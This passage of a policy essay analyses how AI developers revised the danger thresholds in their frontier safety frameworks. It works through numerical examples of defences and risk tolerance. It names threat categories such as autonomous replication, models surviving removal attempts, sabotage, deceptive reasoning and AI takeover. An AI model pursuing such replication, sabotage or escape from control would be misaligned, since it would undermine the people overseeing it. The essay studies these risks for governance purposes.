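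However, governments can share through the channel only what they know and are willing to admit. A country whose own company had lost control of a model would have strong reasons to wait before reporting it. Unofficial contacts may make it a little easier to be candid. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* comes from a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019, and explores whether the two countries could work together against misuse by terrorists and criminals. Cooperation is probably easiest to start there, since neither government wants a terrorist to have a pandemic weapon.

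### One model, two countries

Defences differ between countries, so the upper edge does too. Suppose country A has sturdy infrastructure and good disease monitoring, which cut the risk of catastrophe from an openly available model to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Country B has neither. B's upper edge is at 45, as in the first worked example, and A's is at 55, so a model at level 50 is useful and safe in A but too dangerous in B.

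*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country's gains from AI depend on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and disruption, so a well-prepared country may gain more than a less prepared one with better models. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the US give priority to resilience rather than try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down.

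However, A's edge is at 55 only if disasters that begin in B stay there. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine, and a contagious pathogen would do the same. Suppose half of the catastrophes that begin in B also reach A. At level 50, A then faces a yearly risk of 0.5% from attacks at home and 1% from attacks in B. The total of 1.5% exceeds its 1% tolerance, so its edge falls from 55 to about 47, below the level at which systems become useful.

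A could respond by improving its own defences again. Halving the risk from attacks at home would raise its edge to about 48, while halving the risk from attacks in B instead would raise A's edge to 50. In this example, the safer country gains more from paying for its neighbour's defences than from adding to its own.

Which countries' defences matter depends on how easily the harm spreads across borders. Theft of hospital records in one country does little damage elsewhere, so a developer could reasonably consider each country's defences separately. For pandemic weapons, the defences of the least prepared country matter most, because an outbreak there can spread to others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can try to block access from poorly prepared countries, but attackers can hide their location, and nobody can restrict an open-weight model in this way.

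### Should developers count on defences that don't exist yet?

A company that wants to release a model can use adaptation as an excuse, because nobody can immediately disprove the claim that society will adapt. Suppose a model at level 55 carries a 4% yearly risk with open access, and a planned defence would reduce this to 1%. If the company releases the model now, the risk is 4% until the defence is ready. If there is a 60% chance that the defence is ready in a year, the expected risk in the second year is 2.2%, more than twice the tolerance. The company can't take back an open-weight release if the plan fails.

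Some harms, such as the release of a contagious pathogen, leave no time for a response. A successful takeover would remove the people who were supposed to adapt. For these dangers, a developer should count only defences that are already working.

The best reply, which Bernardi and colleagues also make, is that withholding a capability slows defenders too. A hospital can't use an unreleased model to check its software, so flaws the model could have found may still be there when attackers get a model of their own. If a company withholds a model for a year and nobody uses that time to prepare, the company gains little beyond the delay.

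Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic tried to do with Glasswing, answers much of this objection. But the results suggest that access was not the main constraint. Nearly eight months after the project began, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source vulnerabilities Anthropic counted. At that rate, patching the rest would take more than four years, while open-weight models catch up at hacking in about half a year. The rate may well improve, and some of the flaws hardly matter. Still, neither holding the model back for another six months nor giving it to more people who only search for flaws would clear the backlog. Paying people to check reports, write patches and install them would do more to raise the edge.

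## How have developers redrawn their danger thresholds as models approached them?

Better defences raise the actual upper limit of useful but safe AI. Developers can also change the stated limit by rewriting the thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic has published nine versions of its scaling policy since September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025, and Google DeepMind has revised its framework several times since May 2024.

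A developer can loosen its policy by raising a threshold, so that fewer models count as dangerous, or by keeping the threshold and requiring less of itself once a model crosses it. The table covers only changes to thresholds.

| Date | Change | Effect on the edge |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards | Up |
| February 2025 | Google drops its autonomy threshold and adds levels for deceptive reasoning | Up for survival, down for takeover |
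| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Down for skilled actors |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion and demotes autonomous replication | Up |
| September 2025 | Google adds harmful manipulation | Down |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the lower of its two AI research thresholds | Up |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes radiological and nuclear weapons and adds sabotage | Up for weapons, down for sabotage |
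| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines help with novel weapons | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Anthropic revises its AI research threshold | Up, or only clarified |

### Autonomous replication loses its place

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three developers stopped using autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had adopted the ARA threshold partly to have some limit in place while it learned more about the threats, but by October 2024 it believed that ARA, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. By 2025 the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Version 3.0 dropped the checkpoint,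 and Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic now assumes its models are autonomous.

Google's first framework had a critical level for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google left that level out of the February 2025 version. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI classified the ability to survive and replicate in the wild as Critical. In 2025 OpenAI moved that ability to a list of research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds.

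These changes raised the limit on how capable a model can be and still count as safe, and the evidence mostly supports them. Open-weight models that could copy themselves in 2024 have not caused a catastrophe. But that evidence concerns simple copying, so it is much weaker support for having no threshold for a system that could survive a serious attempt to remove it. The companies could have redefined autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as the ability to survive such an attempt, instead of demoting it.

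### Persuasion: dropped by one company, added by another

OpenAI's 2023 framework also had a threshold for persuasion. A model would be Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the threshold in 2025, arguing that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the rewritten framework as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations after release. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He grants that persuasion needs a response from society as a whole but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it.

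Five months later, Google added a critical level for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes persuasion in a footnote as a potential risk that the company did not yet understand well enough to include. Google had much the same commercial reasons as OpenAI to leave persuasion out, so convenience alone doesn't explain why the companies made different choices. However, a company gives up very little by adding a level that no model has reached.

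Fortune also reported that OpenAI had loosened its release rule. The company had promised not to release a model with more than "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high"-risk model with suitable safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could have passed under either rule.

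The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the new version is not much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The commentary praises OpenAI for giving prominence to misalignment in models used inside the company, a subject the old version had barely touched.

### How two AI research thresholds became one

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. A model would cross the higher threshold if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

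On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect without the lower threshold. The remaining threshold would be crossed if AI compressed two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. GovAI identifies this as Anthropic's earlier working definition of the higher threshold.

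This clearly raised the danger threshold, which now amounts to a 100% speed-up of progress. Mowshowitz collected rough estimates of how much Opus 4.6 would have sped progress up. Opus 4.6's own estimate was 9%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's was about 30%. Models' guesses about this are weak evidence, and Mowshowitz suspects the true figure was higher. Still, Opus 4.6 was probably far below the new threshold, although it had been hard to show that it was below the old one. Mowshowitz wanted another threshold between the two.

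In Anthropic's favour, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model. Anthropic therefore did some of the work that the lower threshold would have required, but after version 3.0 it no longer had to write the affirmative case.

Anthropic later revised its definition of doubling the pace twice. In April 2026 it specified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the pace means multiplying it by 81 in a year. In July it added that the threshold is not met if the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

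For example, suppose capability used to rise by 10 points a year. Good ideas have become harder to find, so without AI it would now rise by only 5, but with AI it still rises by 10. AI has doubled the pace, but the company is moving no faster than before, so under the July wording it has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue without speeding up, and that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. That purpose is reasonable, but the change raises the threshold for anyone who had understood the earlier wording as a comparison with a world without AI.

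The details mattered because Anthropic was close to the threshold. The July wording took effect on the 8th, a week before the August Risk Report's assessment date. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR later used figures in the private version of that report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the policy and METR's public findings in early November and concluded that it had.

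On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company tentatively judged that this model alone had not met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision, and the filing doesn't specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when.

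### Weapons, hacking and sabotage

Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy. GovAI found no explanation in the text and guessed that Anthropic had come to think an AI-assisted catastrophe with these weapons was unlikely. This guess fits the company's view, in its Risk Report, that materials are the main obstacle.

Anthropic had never set a separate threshold for hacking. In 2025 it listed hacking as an ability that might need stronger safeguards, but said it might not need them if defenders could use the same skills. Removing hacking from the list therefore changed no threshold, but it ended a public promise to work out where one should be. The timing was poor, since within two months Anthropic had a model that could find severe software flaws in large numbers. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic removed hacking because its models would have passed every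 test for it.

The sabotage category lowered the danger threshold. It covers models that an organisation relies on heavily and that have only a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and for subterfuge. But a company whose model reaches this threshold doesn't have to do much. Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe such models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk.

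The threshold for help to skilled weapons makers has changed twice since 2025.

| Version | Who gets the help | What the help must do | Severity floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | State programmes with moderate resources | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons | None stated |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Assist with a new weapon | Far beyond COVID-19 |
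| 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Replace a scarce, world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company called this a clarification, but two parts of the definition changed in substance. The minimum severity fell, which makes the threshold easier to reach, while the kind of help that counts became narrower, which makes it harder to reach. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing a specialist is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring every other route.

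Which change matters more depends on how much of the risk comes from models that replace a specialist. Suppose that "far beyond" COVID-19 meant ten times as bad, and that a disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely. Lowering the floor then makes the definition cover ten times as much risk, which lowers the edge by about 17 points on the invented scale. If two thirds of that risk comes from models that replace a specialist, leaving out the rest raises the edge by only 3 points, so the revised definition is much stricter overall. If only a tenth does, the two changes cancel out.

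The revision took effect shortly before Anthropic decided in June, in a close call, that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold. Under the February wording, the model's ability to help such teams would have counted for more, but the higher severity floor might still have kept the model below the threshold.

### The end of the implied promise to pause

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

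The commitment always had an exception, and GovAI traces how it grew. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

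Version 3.0 removed the commitment. Anthropic's main argument is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It kept narrower promises for a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will make one as strong, again delaying its model if necessary.

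Mowshowitz points out that these promises don't cover the most likely case, in which a close competitor has worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead in that case. So the written threshold stayed the same, but Anthropic no longer had to stop at it if it had such a competitor.

In November 2026, Anthropic held back new models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In April, it had specified that it remained free to do this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers should slow down now.

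The pause suggests that a company may hold a model back even without a firm commitment to do so. But the commitment was meant to let people outside Anthropic predict a pause and object if it didn't happen, and in October they could do neither on the basis of the company's policy.

### The case for changing the rules

Anthropic argues that its early thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they could not prove it was high either, and laboratory trials finished too late to settle the question. The company took precautions when it was unsure, but it could hardly persuade governments to act on evidence it found unclear.

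The old policy also gave companies a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Suppose a company expects to lose $5 billion if people find out that it ignored a crossing, and that declaring one would cost it $4 billion in delays. Declaring then saves money only if the company is more than 80% sure that the model has crossed. If declaring costs only $10 million in testing and reports, the figure falls to 0.2%. Less expensive consequences make a company more honest about its models, but they also provide less safety. Anthropic's declaration in November fits this account, since it came before any single model had clearly crossed the threshold and at a time when crossing it no longer automatically meant stopping.

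Mowshowitz accepts some loosening, because a company that could never relax its rules would have to make them weak from the start. But he thinks it should be much harder to change them, especially when a model is about to cross one, and that companies should accept some real disadvantages even when a rule has come to look foolish. Otherwise they will find reasons to change whichever rule would block the next release. He now takes the frameworks "seriously" but not "literally". For example, he expects a developer to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even when it hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release, but he objects that outsiders have to trust them to keep doing so.

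GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund initially opposed version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would break or explain away. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover models the public never sees.

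Williams and Freund's approval depends on what happens next. Anthropic still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could also have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

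### Learning or convenience?

The direction of the changes alone doesn't show whether companies made them because they had learned more. A company that starts with cautious thresholds should expect to loosen some of them as it learns, and Anthropic admits that its ARA threshold was a stopgap. But learning should sometimes show that a threshold was too high. Several changes did tighten the rules, though most of them placed little burden on the companies at the time. Tightening is better evidence of learning if it would delay a model that the company already wants to release.

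Keeping a threshold unchanged when it holds up development is also good evidence, and OpenAI did this in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It kept the existing definition and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

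Some of this was a response to the attack on Hugging Face, so the threshold was only part of the reason. OpenAI also released Astra once it had strengthened the safeguards, as its framework allows. Even so, a model approached the threshold and the company made a real sacrifice without moving it. OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the framework. If the new version raised the Critical level just after a model had reached it, the change would look much more like one made for convenience.

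The timing of the reasons also matters. Anthropic publishes a short explanation with each new version, and it released the May and July 2026 revisions before its public verdicts on the models they affected. That is better than explaining a change afterwards. But a company sees its own test results long before anyone else, so it could still have known them when it settled on its reasons. Evaluators working inside the company with employee-level access might be able to check this. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

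Outside reviewers have so far examined the risks of models much more than the rules for judging those risks. METR examined whether Anthropic's models were dangerous and whether they had crossed a threshold, but no outside reviewer has to approve a change to the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, but it did not request one for the report published in August.

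A company could make its revisions much easier to judge by also testing new models against the old wording for perhaps a year after each change. For the entry-level researcher threshold, this would show which models since February 2026 would have required an affirmative case. If those models all proved harmless, the company would have good evidence that the change was right.
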